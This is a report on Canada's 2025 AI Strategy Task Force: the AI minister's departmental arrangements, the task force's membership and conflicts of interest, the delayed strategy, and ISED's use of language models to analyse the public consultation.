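# Canada's 2025 AI Strategy Task Force: Launch and Mandate

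## Canada's AI strategy, its minister and its department

On September 26, 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence, named the AI Strategy Task Force, a temporary group of outside experts, to advise him on a new national AI strategy. He gave the group 30 days for the work, and it grew from 26 members to 28. The government launched the new strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that supports Solomon, now lists the task force's mandate as complete.

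When Solomon took office, Canada already had an eight-year-old AI strategy that had grown in stages, but by 2025 most federal money for AI no longer came through it. Solomon also had to work through a department that another minister heads, and which already had two panels of AI experts to consult.

### From research to compute

Canada's AI strategy began as a program for scientists. In its 2017 budget, the government proposed 125 million Canadian dollars to launch the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy and chose the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a national research organisation, to run it. The strategy was meant to get the main centres of expertise in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton to work together and to draw companies to Canada, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). CIFAR spent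 the money on funded research posts, called the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and on three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. By June 2022, there were more than 100 chairs, half of them held by international researchers, and the institutes had trained more than 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows (Government of Canada, 2022).

The strategy's second phase aimed to produce Canadian AI companies and get other Canadian companies to use AI, which good research had not done by itself. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2021* (2021) proposed $443.8 million over ten years, including $185 million for commercialization. Of that $185 million, $60 million was for the three institutes to help businesses adopt AI, and $125 million was for the Global Innovation Clusters, industry-led groups that fund projects jointly with companies. Research remained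 a priority, with CIFAR still receiving the largest share, about $208 million. Smaller sums went to computing capacity for researchers ($40 million) and technical standards ($8.6 million). The government did not launch the second phase until June 2022, fourteen months after the budget. In late 2024 it added another $174 million for commercialization, which ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* counts as part of the same phase.

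The three commitments come to about $742 million. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes officials wrote for Solomon in December 2025, describes that sum as invested "to date". This overstates what has been spent, because the total includes all the money governments have promised, and CIFAR's share of the 2021 funding runs until fiscal year 2030–31.

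On April 7, 2024, then-Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a $2.4 billion AI package for the coming budget, including $2 billion for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. That $2 billion is more than two and a half times everything the government has committed to the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy since 2017. It went into a separate program, the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which the government launched that December. According to ISED's later breakdown, the program has $700 million to attract private data-centre projects, up to $300 million to offset what Canadian firms pay for computing, and up to $1 billion for public infrastructure, most of it for a new Canadian-owned supercomputer.

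The Prime Minister's Office listed smaller amounts for the rest of the package. The regional development agencies received $200 million to support AI start-ups and encourage adoption, a program for small and medium-sized businesses received $100 million, and retraining for workers whom AI might displace received $50 million. Another $50 million was for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and funds outside research on the risks of advanced AI as well as doing some of its own. The package also included $5.1 million for a commissioner's office to enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill then before Parliament that would have regulated the AI systems with the greatest potential for harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the Liberal government ended the parliamentary session, according to *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers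 and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025), published by the business news site The Logic.

In March 2025 the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) put federal commitments to AI and digital research infrastructure since 2016 at more than $4.4 billion. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy accounts for about a sixth of that. Whoever next took responsibility for AI would inherit a strategy that was national in name but left out the government's biggest AI program, and Canada had no AI law.

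### A minister without a department

On May 13, 2025, two weeks after winning a general election, Prime Minister Mark Carney split the job of minister of innovation, science and industry between Mélanie Joly and Evan Solomon. Joly, until then the foreign minister, became Minister of Industry. Solomon, a former television host who had just won his first seat in Parliament, became Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. He took on the compute program and a campaign promise of $2.5 billion for broadband and data centres, according to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*.

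Evan Solomon's post as AI minister did not come with a department. AI had until then fallen largely under the industry portfolio, and the industry department went to Joly. The Canadian Press was using the word loosely when it wrote that Carney had created "a new artificial intelligence ministry", in a story that ran in North Shore News as *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first ever federal AI minister* (2025). In Darpan Magazine's version of the wire report, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said there were unanswered questions about how cabinet would divide responsibility for the file.

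The federal *Salaries Act* (1985) lists the ministers who receive a salary, nearly all of them by title. The list includes the Minister of Industry but no minister for AI. Its last entry allows for "three additional ministers" with no fixed title, and Solomon must hold one of these places. Cabinet provided him with staff under a section that applies only to that entry and four others: La Francophonie; science; small business and tourism; and sport and persons with disabilities.

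Cabinet used the section twice, both times by order in council, a formal decision that the Governor General makes on the advice of ministers, in this case the prime minister. The first, the Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025), P.C. 2025-481, dates from the day of Solomon's appointment. Its single sentence assigns both departments to support him. The Department of Industry is the legal name of ISED. Cabinet probably included Canadian Heritage, the culture department, because the department had shared responsibility for digital files under earlier governments.

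On July 3, cabinet made a second order, P.C. 2025-571, published in the Canada Gazette as *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025). It repealed the May order, P.C. 2025-481, and designated only the Department of Industry (ISED) to support the AI minister. This ended Canadian Heritage's formal duty to support the minister after 51 days. The order gives no reason for the change. ISED was still the only designated department when Solomon named the task force.

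Section 5 of the Government of Canada's *Salaries Act* (2018), in wording that dates from June 2018, gives a minister in Solomon's position two forms of "support". He may use the designated department's services and facilities, and he may delegate any of his own powers, duties or functions to its officers and employees. The section also has a narrower arrangement, under which cabinet designates a department for particular responsibilities and the minister must use that department for them. Cabinet chose the general version for Solomon, which covers all of his responsibilities but does not require him to use the department. Neither version puts the supported minister in charge of the department.

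The limits of the arrangement are clearest in financial matters. Certain financial powers over a department, including the power to write off debts, belong to the minister who presides over it, who for ISED is Joly. Under the section that assigns these powers, she may delegate them to Solomon but does not have to.

On the day of Solomon's appointment, cabinet also put him in charge of the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario (FedDev Ontario), which funds businesses in the region. A third order, P.C. 2025-486, published in the Canada Gazette as *Order Transferring from the Minister of Industry to the Minister of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), transferred the "powers, duties and functions" for the agency from Joly's post to his. The two support orders transfer no such powers and only give him the use of a department for AI.

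Day to day, the sharing depends on officials. A civil servant called the deputy minister runs each Canadian department under its minister, and larger departments also have associate deputy ministers. Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister at ISED, works for Solomon. Schaan had been the department's senior AI official before he became deputy secretary to the cabinet for artificial intelligence at the Privy Council Office, the civil service department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Carney then assigned him to give "direct support" to the new minister, in senior appointments that the Prime Minister's Office announced around June 2025. His official ISED biography, *Mark Schaan*, dates this role from July, when cabinet settled on a single department, and his confirmation as associate deputy minister from October. Solomon therefore has something close to his own deputy minister,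 in a department that has another deputy minister and another minister above him.

Even people close to the arrangement talk as if it were simpler than it is. At a House of Commons committee hearing in early 2026, the chair introduced Schaan as an official of the Department of Industry, and Solomon then referred to the officials with him as coming from "my department". In the transcript on openparliament.ca, a Bloc Québécois member, Luc Thériault, asked Schaan about his background because, he said, "we have a new AI department". Schaan described his background in political science, then social policy at Oxford, then, among other things, Canada's first regulatory approach to AI, but did not address the remark about a new department.

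Under this arrangement, the task force would advise a minister who could set priorities and speak for the government on AI, but who would need Joly's department to turn any of its advice into a program.

### The advisers already in place

ISED also housed the government's two standing panels on AI. The older, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, dates from May 2019. It advises on how Canada can build on its strengths in AI, spread the economic benefits, and keep the technology in line with Canadian values.

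The Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence had helped to renew the national strategy once before. In its *Annual report 2020–21*, the council called its own advice "critical" and linked several of the main investments in the 2021 budget, including the $185 million for commercialization, to the findings of a working group it had set up on that subject. An advisory body is not the best judge of its own influence, but the budget did fund the subject the working group had studied, which is consistent with the council's claim.

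In March 2025, two months before Solomon's appointment, François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, appointed new members to the council. Diane Gutiw of the consulting firm CGI and Olivier Blais, a co-founder of the Montréal company Moov AI, became co-chairs. Executives from the AI start-ups Cohere and AltaML and from the retailer Canadian Tire also joined, and the heads of the three institutes stayed on. Hemmadi described the new council as more focused on industry and meant to advise on what was slowing AI adoption and on how to build and use computing infrastructure.

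On the same day, Champagne announced a separate body for research on risk, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which advises the minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the dangers of AI systems and how to address them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner who founded Mila. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists nine other members, mostly from universities and the three institutes. Several have worked at large AI companies. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, a member, told Hemmadi that "no one actually has a good plan" for the arrival of machines that match and then exceed human abilities. Bengio and Elissa Strome, who oversees the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, sit on both bodies.

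On paper, the government could already get advice on nearly any AI question from its advisory council. ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* covers barriers to adoption, computing infrastructure, research, safety, governance, AI in the public service, jobs, culture, democracy, national security and any other matter relevant to AI policy. When Solomon announced the task force on September 24, 2025, he said it would look at research, adoption, commercialization, investment, safety and trust, skills, infrastructure and security. It seems the council could already have taken up all of these subjects. Hemmadi (2025) pointed out in *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy* that the government had recast the council "as recently as March".

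The council was not designed to work quickly, however. Under its terms of reference, members are unpaid, serve for two years and meet four to six times a year, always by videoconference. ISED acts as its secretariat, may direct its program of work, and must approve any report before publication. The terms still name the "Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry", a job that Carney had split, as the minister who receives the council's advice and appoints its members. The safety group's terms give the same minister both roles, but the group meets more often, every six to eight weeks.

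The council also appears not to have been very active, judging by the public record. ISED's *Meeting summaries* has no entries between November 24, 2023 and June 25, 2025, a gap of nineteen months. At the June meeting, the new members introduced themselves and discussed AI in the federal public service and Canada's plans for the G7. The summary does not mention a new national strategy. Philip Jennings, ISED's deputy minister, ended the meeting by promising to work with the co-chairs on topics for later ones. As of August 2026, the department had posted no summaries of later meetings, though some may have taken place, since the terms allow publication but do not require it. Still, a new national strategy would have been an obvious topic for the newly appointed council, which was waiting for its next one three months before the task force began.

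Solomon wanted another body, although he could have given the existing council that subject, a deadline and a few more members. The council had done similar work in 2021, and ISED already had the staff to run it.

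## What the task force was asked to do and who sat on it

On September 24, 2025, Solomon announced in a keynote speech at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal, that a new task force would advise on the strategy. He did not say who would be on it. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025) put its size at "about 20 representatives from industry, academia and civil society". Two days after the speech, Solomon named 26 members.

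Accounts differ on where Solomon named the members. CADE's *Canada launches AI Strategy Task Force and opens public consultation* (2025) places the announcement at a news conference in Ottawa, but Toronto is more likely. Hemmadi reported on September 24 that Solomon would name the members at an event in Toronto that Friday. Hemmadi (2025), in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders who will help*, then covered the announcement from Toronto, where Solomon gave a speech at the Empire Club of Canada. The government's release names no city, at least in the version that the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics reprinted as *Government of Canada Launches AI Strategy Task Force and Public Engagement* (2025).

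### Eight themes and no joint report

According to the release, members were to "consult their networks" and make recommendations on their "respective areas of expertise" to inform the new strategy. The government assigned each member to one of eight themes. The final list, from ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, includes Doyin Adeyemi and Sarah Ryan, who joined after the launch.

| Theme | Members |
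|---|---|
| Research and talent | Gail Murphy (University of British Columbia), Diane Gutiw (CGI), Michael Bowling (University of Alberta), Arvind Gupta (University of Toronto) |
| Adoption across industry and governments | Olivier Blais (Moov AI), Cari Covent (technology executive), Dan Debow (Build Canada) |
| Commercialization of AI | Louis Têtu (Coveo), Michael Serbinis (League), Adam Keating (CoLab) |
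| Scaling champions and attracting investment | Patrick Pichette (Inovia Capital), Ajay Agrawal (University of Toronto), Sonia Sennik (Creative Destruction Lab), Ben Bergen (Council of Canadian Innovators) |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | Mary Wells (University of Waterloo), Joelle Pineau (Cohere), Taylor Owen (Center for Media, Technology and Democracy), Doyin Adeyemi (University of Toronto student) |
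| Education and skills | Natiea Vinson (First Nations Technology Council), Alex LaPlante (Royal Bank of Canada), David Naylor (University of Toronto), Sarah Ryan (Canadian Union of Public Employees) |
| Infrastructure | Garth Gibson (Vdura), Ian Rae (Aptum), Marc Etienne Ouimette (Digital Moment) |
| Security | Shelly Bruce (Centre for International Governance Innovation), James Neufeld (Samdesk), Sam Ramadori (LawZero) |

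In its release, the government distinguished the task force, which had a "mission-focused, time-limited mandate", from the Advisory Council on AI, which would continue and advise on how to implement the new strategy. The task force's work would end once it had contributed ideas for the strategy. Its members would have no formal role in checking whether the government did what the strategy promised.

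Gutiw and Blais, the council's co-chairs, both sat on the task force, Gutiw for research and talent and Blais for adoption. This gave them a say in the strategy, though the council itself had not been given the job. Hemmadi wrote that there was "little overlap" between the new group and the existing panels, which is true of the number of shared members.

The task force could only advise. Its mandate was to inform a strategy that the government would write, and nothing in the release obliged Solomon to accept a recommendation or explain why he had rejected one. The Government of Canada's *Ministers Joly and Solomon meet the future of AI at ALL IN* (2025), released the day before Solomon named the members, described the group's role less carefully, as being to "chart the next phase" of the strategy.

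The government named no chair and did not ask for a common text, so the members reported separately and did not have to agree. ISED counted 32 reports from the 28 members, some of whom sent more than one. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* reviewed all 348 pages and found that the members broadly agreed on the problem: Canada is strong in AI research but weak at turning it into business, and it is short of computing power and capital. Their solutions, however, often conflicted.

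Members disagreed about funding. Michael Serbinis, who runs the health technology company League, asked for new financing programs worth a combined $9 billion, according to *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry* (Hemmadi, 2026). Sam Ramadori of LawZero, a non-profit AI lab, wrote that Canada did not need "yet another tax incentive or funding program" and should overhaul how governments and companies buy and use technology. Members also disagreed about whether to create new institutions. David Naylor, a former president of the University of Toronto, advised against new AI agencies, while Garth Gibson of the data storage company Vdura proposed a new facility to reproduce and document advances made abroad.

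If the task force had written a joint report, its members would have had to settle these differences or describe them vaguely. Separate reports probably gave Solomon blunter and more detailed proposals. They also meant that he could find a task force member to support almost any course he chose.

Some members also went beyond their assigned themes. Natiea Vinson, whom the government had assigned to education and skills, asked for $5.2 billion to close the gap in internet connectivity for First Nations by 2030, and for a share of the federal compute money for Indigenous governments and organisations. Ramadori, assigned to security, also wrote about procurement. Others kept closer to their themes. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* presented its recommendations as a submission on safe AI and public trust, and Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency,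 wrote about cybersecurity.

### From 26 members to 28

Going by the main job on ISED's list, 11 of the first 26 members worked for companies or investment firms. Cari Covent, a technology executive who had led AI work at Canadian Tire, brings the business total to 12. Seven members came from universities and seven from other organisations. Three of those other organisations exist largely to help technology businesses: the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents them in Ottawa; Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups; and Build Canada, a policy group founded by technology entrepreneurs. By this count, 15 of the 26 came from business or from groups that work on its behalf.

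Counting members by employer is crude because many had worked in more than one sector. Ajay Agrawal is a professor of management who also founded Creative Destruction Lab and co-founded Intrepid Growth Partners, an investment firm. Gibson used to run the Vector Institute. Marc Etienne Ouimette is listed as chair of Digital Moment, an education charity, and a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, but he had earlier worked on policy for Amazon Web Services. Ramadori had run BrainBox AI, a Montréal start-up, before he joined LawZero.

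Sarah Ryan, a senior research officer at the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), joined the group within two weeks as its 27th member, under the education and skills theme. The Canadian Press reported 27 members, including one from a public sector union, in *Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025) on October 8. Doyin Adeyemi, a joint law and business student at the University of Toronto, became the 28th member in mid-October, under the safe AI and public trust theme.

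Some later accounts refer to 27 "original" members because their writers first saw the list after Ryan had joined. *Evidence of meeting #20 for Science and Research*, on openparliament.ca, records Solomon telling a House of Commons committee in December that the task force had brought together leaders from "research, industry, labour and civil society". The September description had not mentioned labour, and one member accounted for the addition.

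### Who was missing

Critics objected first to how heavily industry was represented. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told The Canadian Press that the membership was "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies". She noted that few members specialised in social science or AI ethics, and none were experts on AI's environmental effects. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the urgency of the exercise but also thought the group leaned towards industry, and asked who would argue for education and for spreading the benefits to every Canadian. A coalition from the cultural sector told MPs it was disappointed to have no one on the task force, given the threat AI poses to its work.

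Solomon's spokesperson replied that the task force had "a diverse group of folks from across Canada as well as across sectors". That is true, but Scassa's complaint was about proportions. The distribution of members across themes supports her more clearly than the count by employer. Ten of the first 26 members were assigned to adoption, commercialization and scaling, and three to safety and public trust, including an executive at an AI company. The imbalance is slightly smaller than these numbers suggest, because the seat for LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded to work on safe AI, was listed under security.

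Scassa also objected to telling members to consult their networks, which she wrote "sounds a lot like insider networking" and would not ensure that diverse voices had fair representation. The release set no rules on whom members should speak to or how they should account for those conversations. Appointing a few more members would not have ensured fair representation, because people's professional networks tend to resemble them. The government also ran a public consultation during the same month that was open to anyone. But it drew thousands of responses, while Solomon later said that he had personally read the task force's reports.

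In an open letter, a coalition of non-profit groups called the task force "industry-dominated" and asked for a separate council of civil society and communities to sit beside it, according to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. The coalition included the Ontario Nonprofit Network and the Centre for Social Innovation.

The sharpest dispute was over race. Gideon Christian, who studies AI and racial bias at the University of Calgary's law school, noticed that none of the 27 members he saw on the list was Black. In Policy Options, he cited facial recognition systems that misidentify Black people and policing software that learns from biased crime data, and argued that the government had left out the community that AI harms most. When he asked Solomon's office about it, the office replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member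 identified as Black. On October 15, Christian and others sent Carney and Solomon an open letter with 60 signatures, asking them to give Black Canadians with relevant expertise a place in AI policy.

Adeyemi's name appeared on the government's list the same day, according to National Magazine's *‘A clear act of tokenism’*. The title is Christian's description of the appointment. He wrote that the government had passed over many Black AI experts and chosen someone without substantive expertise in the field, in what looked like a reaction to criticism. He did not object to including a student as such. He declined to make a submission to the consultation because he did not want to lend the task force legitimacy.

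The timing does not prove that the letter prompted the appointment, since the government would have had to find and appoint someone within hours and may have begun looking earlier. An earlier search would hardly help the government's case, however, because Christian had already raised the question with Solomon's office and one of his LinkedIn posts had drawn more than 100,000 views. Adeyemi's report did address the subject the signatories cared about. According to BetaKit's summary, it called for an audit of how the government uses AI, including the effects on equality.

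Even the union with a seat on the task force wanted broader membership. CUPE (2025) wrote to Solomon in a letter dated November 17, more than two weeks after the public consultation had closed. Its national president, Mark Hancock, welcomed the inclusion of a CUPE employee but argued that one union could not speak for workers in very different sectors. He asked for several unions, civil society groups with knowledge of privacy and human rights, and researchers who study AI's effects on work. He wanted these changes on the Advisory Council as well as on the task force, which stayed at 28 members.

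The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026) records that on February 5, 2026, Luc Thériault read to Solomon from an open letter by some 160 critics of the consultation, who complained that the task force had no representatives of human rights and civil liberties groups. Solomon thanked the 28 members for working quickly but did not defend their selection. He pointed instead to other people he was meeting, including the National Chief of the Assembly of First Nations and, that same morning, a group of Black Canadians in technology who had raised concerns about bias. In effect, he answered that the task force was not the only way to be heard. By then, though, its members had submitted their reports, and he described the strategy as in its final stages.

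### Members with something to gain

The government asked task force members to recommend policy for the fields in which they earned their living, so the arrangement created conflicts of interest. ISED's published terms of reference for the Advisory Council address such conflicts. Council members may not represent their firms or use their positions for anyone's gain. They must avoid "real, potential or apparent conflicts of interest" and withdraw from a discussion where necessary, and the minutes must record any withdrawal.

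ISED does not appear to have published any such terms for the task force on pay, disclosure of interests or withdrawal. Its page on the group has only a short description and the list of names. Solomon's office may have set rules privately. The council's rules would have been hard to apply anyway, since a member who writes a report alone has no discussion to withdraw from. A disclosure at the start of each report, stating what its author stood to gain, would have suited the format better.

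ISED published all the individual reports, so readers can see who asked for what. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, an otherwise critical review of the process, Scassa credited the department for this openness.

Some members recommended measures that could benefit their own organizations or programs. Sonia Sennik, the chief executive of Creative Destruction Lab, recommended that the government "supercharge" networks such as Creative Destruction Lab. Ian Rae, whose company Aptum sells cloud computing, proposed a law that would make foreign cloud companies hand operational control of critical services to a Canadian entity. Michael Bowling, an academic who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, called the chairs program an "AI talent factory" and wanted it expanded. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and people who know a program from the inside are often the best judges of it. Members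 also did not always argue for their own side. Covent recommended that federal buyers give priority to AI tools from Canadian-owned firms, and by February 2026 was working for Microsoft.

Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, had the most at stake. The previous government had committed $240 million to the company under the compute strategy, and in August 2025 Cohere signed an agreement with Ottawa to work on AI in the public service. Solomon appeared on a panel with the company at ALL IN on the day he announced the task force, and two of the people he named to it had ties to Cohere.

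Joelle Pineau, Cohere's new chief AI officer and a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, was assigned to safe AI and public trust. An executive of a company that sells AI was therefore advising on how to make AI trustworthy. Her recommendations, as BetaKit summarised them, were fairly general. She wanted support for open-source technology, work to counter the public's negative view of AI, and a way to share private data safely. Improving the public's view of AI would help every AI company, including Cohere.

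Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, was a general partner at Inovia Capital, a major investor in Cohere. In his report he urged the government to declare Cohere Canada's "national LLM champion, and fuel it with large-revenue contracts". Hemmadi reported that Pichette had two deals in mind, one for the public service and one for defence, each worth more than $1 billion. Pichette later told MPs that he sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026 (Morrison, 2026, *New federal ‘digital transformation’ chief says he took the job for $1*). It is unclear whether he had joined the board when he wrote the report. ISED's list of members gives only his post at Inovia.

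In September 2026, Carney chose Pichette to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is meant to modernise government services and use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. In October, the government announced that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, in a financing round that also included Inovia. McIntyre (2026) reports in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* that Conservative MPs questioned Pichette on November 19 about whether he stood to benefit, and that one of them, Dan Mazier, raised Pichette's task force report.

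Pichette said that he had cut all ties with Cohere, that he had played no part in Inovia's latest investment, and that his Inovia holdings would go into a blind trust "in the coming weeks". He acknowledged that he knew before taking the job that the government and Cohere were discussing an investment. His report had little to do with that investment, since federal support for Cohere began before the task force existed. But he had used his seat on a federal advisory body to recommend billions of dollars in contracts for a company his own firm partly owned, and no published rule required him to disclose the interest or recuse himself.

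## The 30-day sprint and the delayed strategy

The government called its October 2025 consultation a "national sprint". While the task force members wrote their reports, the public could answer an online survey or email submissions. Both parts ran roughly to plan, but the strategy came out five months after the date Solomon had promised.

| Step | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | October 1 to 31, 2025 | October 1 to 31, 2025 |
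| Members send in their reports | November 2025 | By December 3, 2025 |
| ISED publishes the reports | No date announced | February 2, 2026 |
| Government launches the strategy | By the end of 2025 | June 4, 2026 |

Solomon set this timetable in his speech at ALL IN. He asked members to report back in November and said the strategy would follow later in the year, according to Global News' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025). On December 3, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that the members had submitted their reports and that officials were translating them. ISED published the reports in February, which Scassa took as a sign that the deadlines had been unrealistic. By then the department had had the reports for at least two months, so the publication date is poor evidence for her claim, though the deadlines may still have been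 unrealistic.

### Ahead of which schedule?

In September, Solomon said a strategy by the end of 2025 would be "almost two years ahead of schedule". He repeated the phrase as the date slipped, applying it in December to a strategy due "in the new year" and on February 5, 2026 to one he would launch "very soon". On February 2, he had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that Carney had asked him to speed up the strategy by almost two years. He did not give the original date in any of these statements.

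Counting forward from the end of 2025 gives a date in late 2027. The government launched the first strategy in 2017 and the second phase in 2022, so Solomon may have been thinking of another renewal after five more years. If so, the June 2026 launch was early by about a year and a half at most. But the government does not seem to have published any such schedule before Solomon said he was ahead of it, and the public could hold him only to the dates he set himself.

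Solomon's reasons for missing those dates changed. Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025) noted that he gave MPs no explanation in December. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* attributed the delay to the need to absorb more than 11,000 submissions. On February 2, Solomon promised the strategy "this quarter". On March 31, the last day of the quarter, he told reporters that it was "ready to go" but that other issues and parliamentary business had delayed it, according to Hemmadi's *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events* (2026). By May 4, he was saying that the industry "has changed dramatically" since the consultation and that he was still meeting labour leaders, environmentalists and young people, according to Global News' *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will analyze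 impact on jobs* (2026).

These explanations are hard to reconcile. The number of submissions can't have caused much delay if Solomon's department processed them in eight days, as he told MPs. A strategy that was ready in March should not have needed more consultation in May, although he had said in March that the government was open to adding new measures.

Scassa offered a more convincing explanation in Advisor.ca's *Delayed federal AI strategy coming soon, says minister*. She thought public worry about AI had grown to need more attention than the government had planned to give it in a strategy that seemed mainly about adopting and developing AI. One source of that worry was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after which it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account and not told the police. Scassa was judging from outside, but the government's outline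 did change in the direction she described. In February, Solomon listed three pillars in the order "build, empower and protect". The Spring Economic Update in April had six, and Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* (2026) lists protecting Canadians first.

### Who answered

ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy: Summary of Inputs* (2026) covers the task force's 32 reports and about 64,600 responses to 26 survey questions. The responses came from more than 11,300 participants, so the average participant answered fewer than six questions. ISED also received close to 300 policy papers and letters that did not follow the survey format.

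About 83% of respondents answered as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Just over half called themselves interested Canadians, 19% represented businesses and 13% were academics or researchers. Almost 6% fell under "other", which included software developers, artists, librarians and civil society, which had no category of its own.

Beyond that, ISED knows little about them. Only 1,860 participants, about one in six, named the sector they worked in, and 35% of those were in information technology or cybersecurity. Some must have chosen more than one sector, because the percentages add up to almost 150. About 3,100 gave their age, and four of them were under 18. A similar number gave their organisation's location, with 7.6% in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. ISED lists the sector percentages as evidence of broad representation on its consultation web page, *Engagements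 on Canada’s next AI strategy*, without mentioning how few people they describe.

The survey questions also leaned towards business. ISED asked ten questions about adoption, commercialization and scaling companies, and three about safety and public trust. One of the ten asked what support Canada's AI champions needed to "own the podium". But according to ISED, many respondents to the questions on scaling companies warned of an AI bubble and wanted education and social safety nets to come before global dominance.

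### How ISED read 64,600 responses

ISED first used SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment from written answers. It then ran the answers through its own "classification pipeline", which used four commercial language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers, sorted them into themes and subthemes, and labelled them by question and sentiment.

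At several stages, staff checked whether the categories made sense and whether the pipeline was sorting at least 90% of responses correctly. Outside researchers advised on the method and suggested using the task force reports to help find important minority opinions. ISED disclosed that officials then wrote the Summary of Inputs partly from the models' output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some directly.

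A 90% success rate would leave as many as 6,500 responses in the wrong category. That might do little harm to a list of broad themes, but ISED did not explain how it had measured success. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, pointed out that the department also did not publish its prompts, explain why it needed four models or say whether personal information had left the country. Respondents could not keep their answers out of the models. Three of the four models came from American companies, an awkward choice for a consultation about digital sovereignty, which is a country's control over its own data and key technology. Attard-Frost accepted that automation has a place in large consultations if officials are open about how they use it.

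The more serious weakness of the Summary of Inputs is that it doesn't include the number of people who held each view. It describes respondents as having "strongly emphasized" attracting talent and concerns about premature deployment as "widespread", but readers can't compare the two. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords in the published responses. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. Counting words is crude, because someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or may think existing law protects it well enough. But the count suggests that harms mattered to respondents about as much as economic benefits. Solomon's office did not tell BetaKit how ISED had weighted the responses.

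ISED wrote that it had analysed the task force reports with "the same approach". On February 5, Luc Thériault asked Solomon whether he had used AI in the consultation. Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that he and his team had read the task force reports "personally", but that AI had helped with the 11,300 public submissions.

Both statements can be true. Solomon could have read the reports in a few days, even though officials also ran them through the pipeline for the public summary. But Thériault had asked about the use of AI, and an MP who heard only Solomon's answer would have wrongly concluded that the department had not used it on the experts' reports.

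### An "illusion of consensus"

Michael Geist, the law professor, repeated the exercise by uploading all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service, and asking each for the main themes and areas of disagreement (Geist, 2026, *An Illusion of Consensus*). He compared the results with the Summary of Inputs and concluded that ISED had softened the experts' advice until it showed a consensus that did not exist.

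Geist found the experts blunt about Canada's failure to turn good research into successful companies, while ISED presented all eight themes as parallel priorities. Several members blamed the government's own slowness, including late funding decisions. Some thought grants had become counterproductive because they shielded companies from the market, and wanted the government to buy from those companies instead. Geist thought the most important difference was over regulation. Almost every member agreed that people must trust AI before they will use it, but some wanted rules quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. He wrote that the official version presented trust as a settled objective.

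Geist also relied on AI, which is an obvious limitation of his method. He asked the models to look for disagreement, so they were more likely to report it than a pipeline built to sort text into themes. *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (Geist, 2026), his own ChatGPT output, opens by describing "a striking level of consensus on diagnosis", with narrower differences over policy. He also slightly overstated his case on procurement, since ISED did report that members wanted the government to be an early customer for AI companies, and mentioned "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" among the barriers.

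His main point still holds, because people who read the reports themselves, including BetaKit's reporter and former ISED policy adviser Jaxson Khan, also found real disagreement in them. Elena Yunusov, head of the Human Feedback Foundation, told Digital Journal that many of the more concrete ideas seemed "toned down" in the Summary of Inputs, though she added that this may be expected of a summary. The document also omits the members' dispute over new funding programs.

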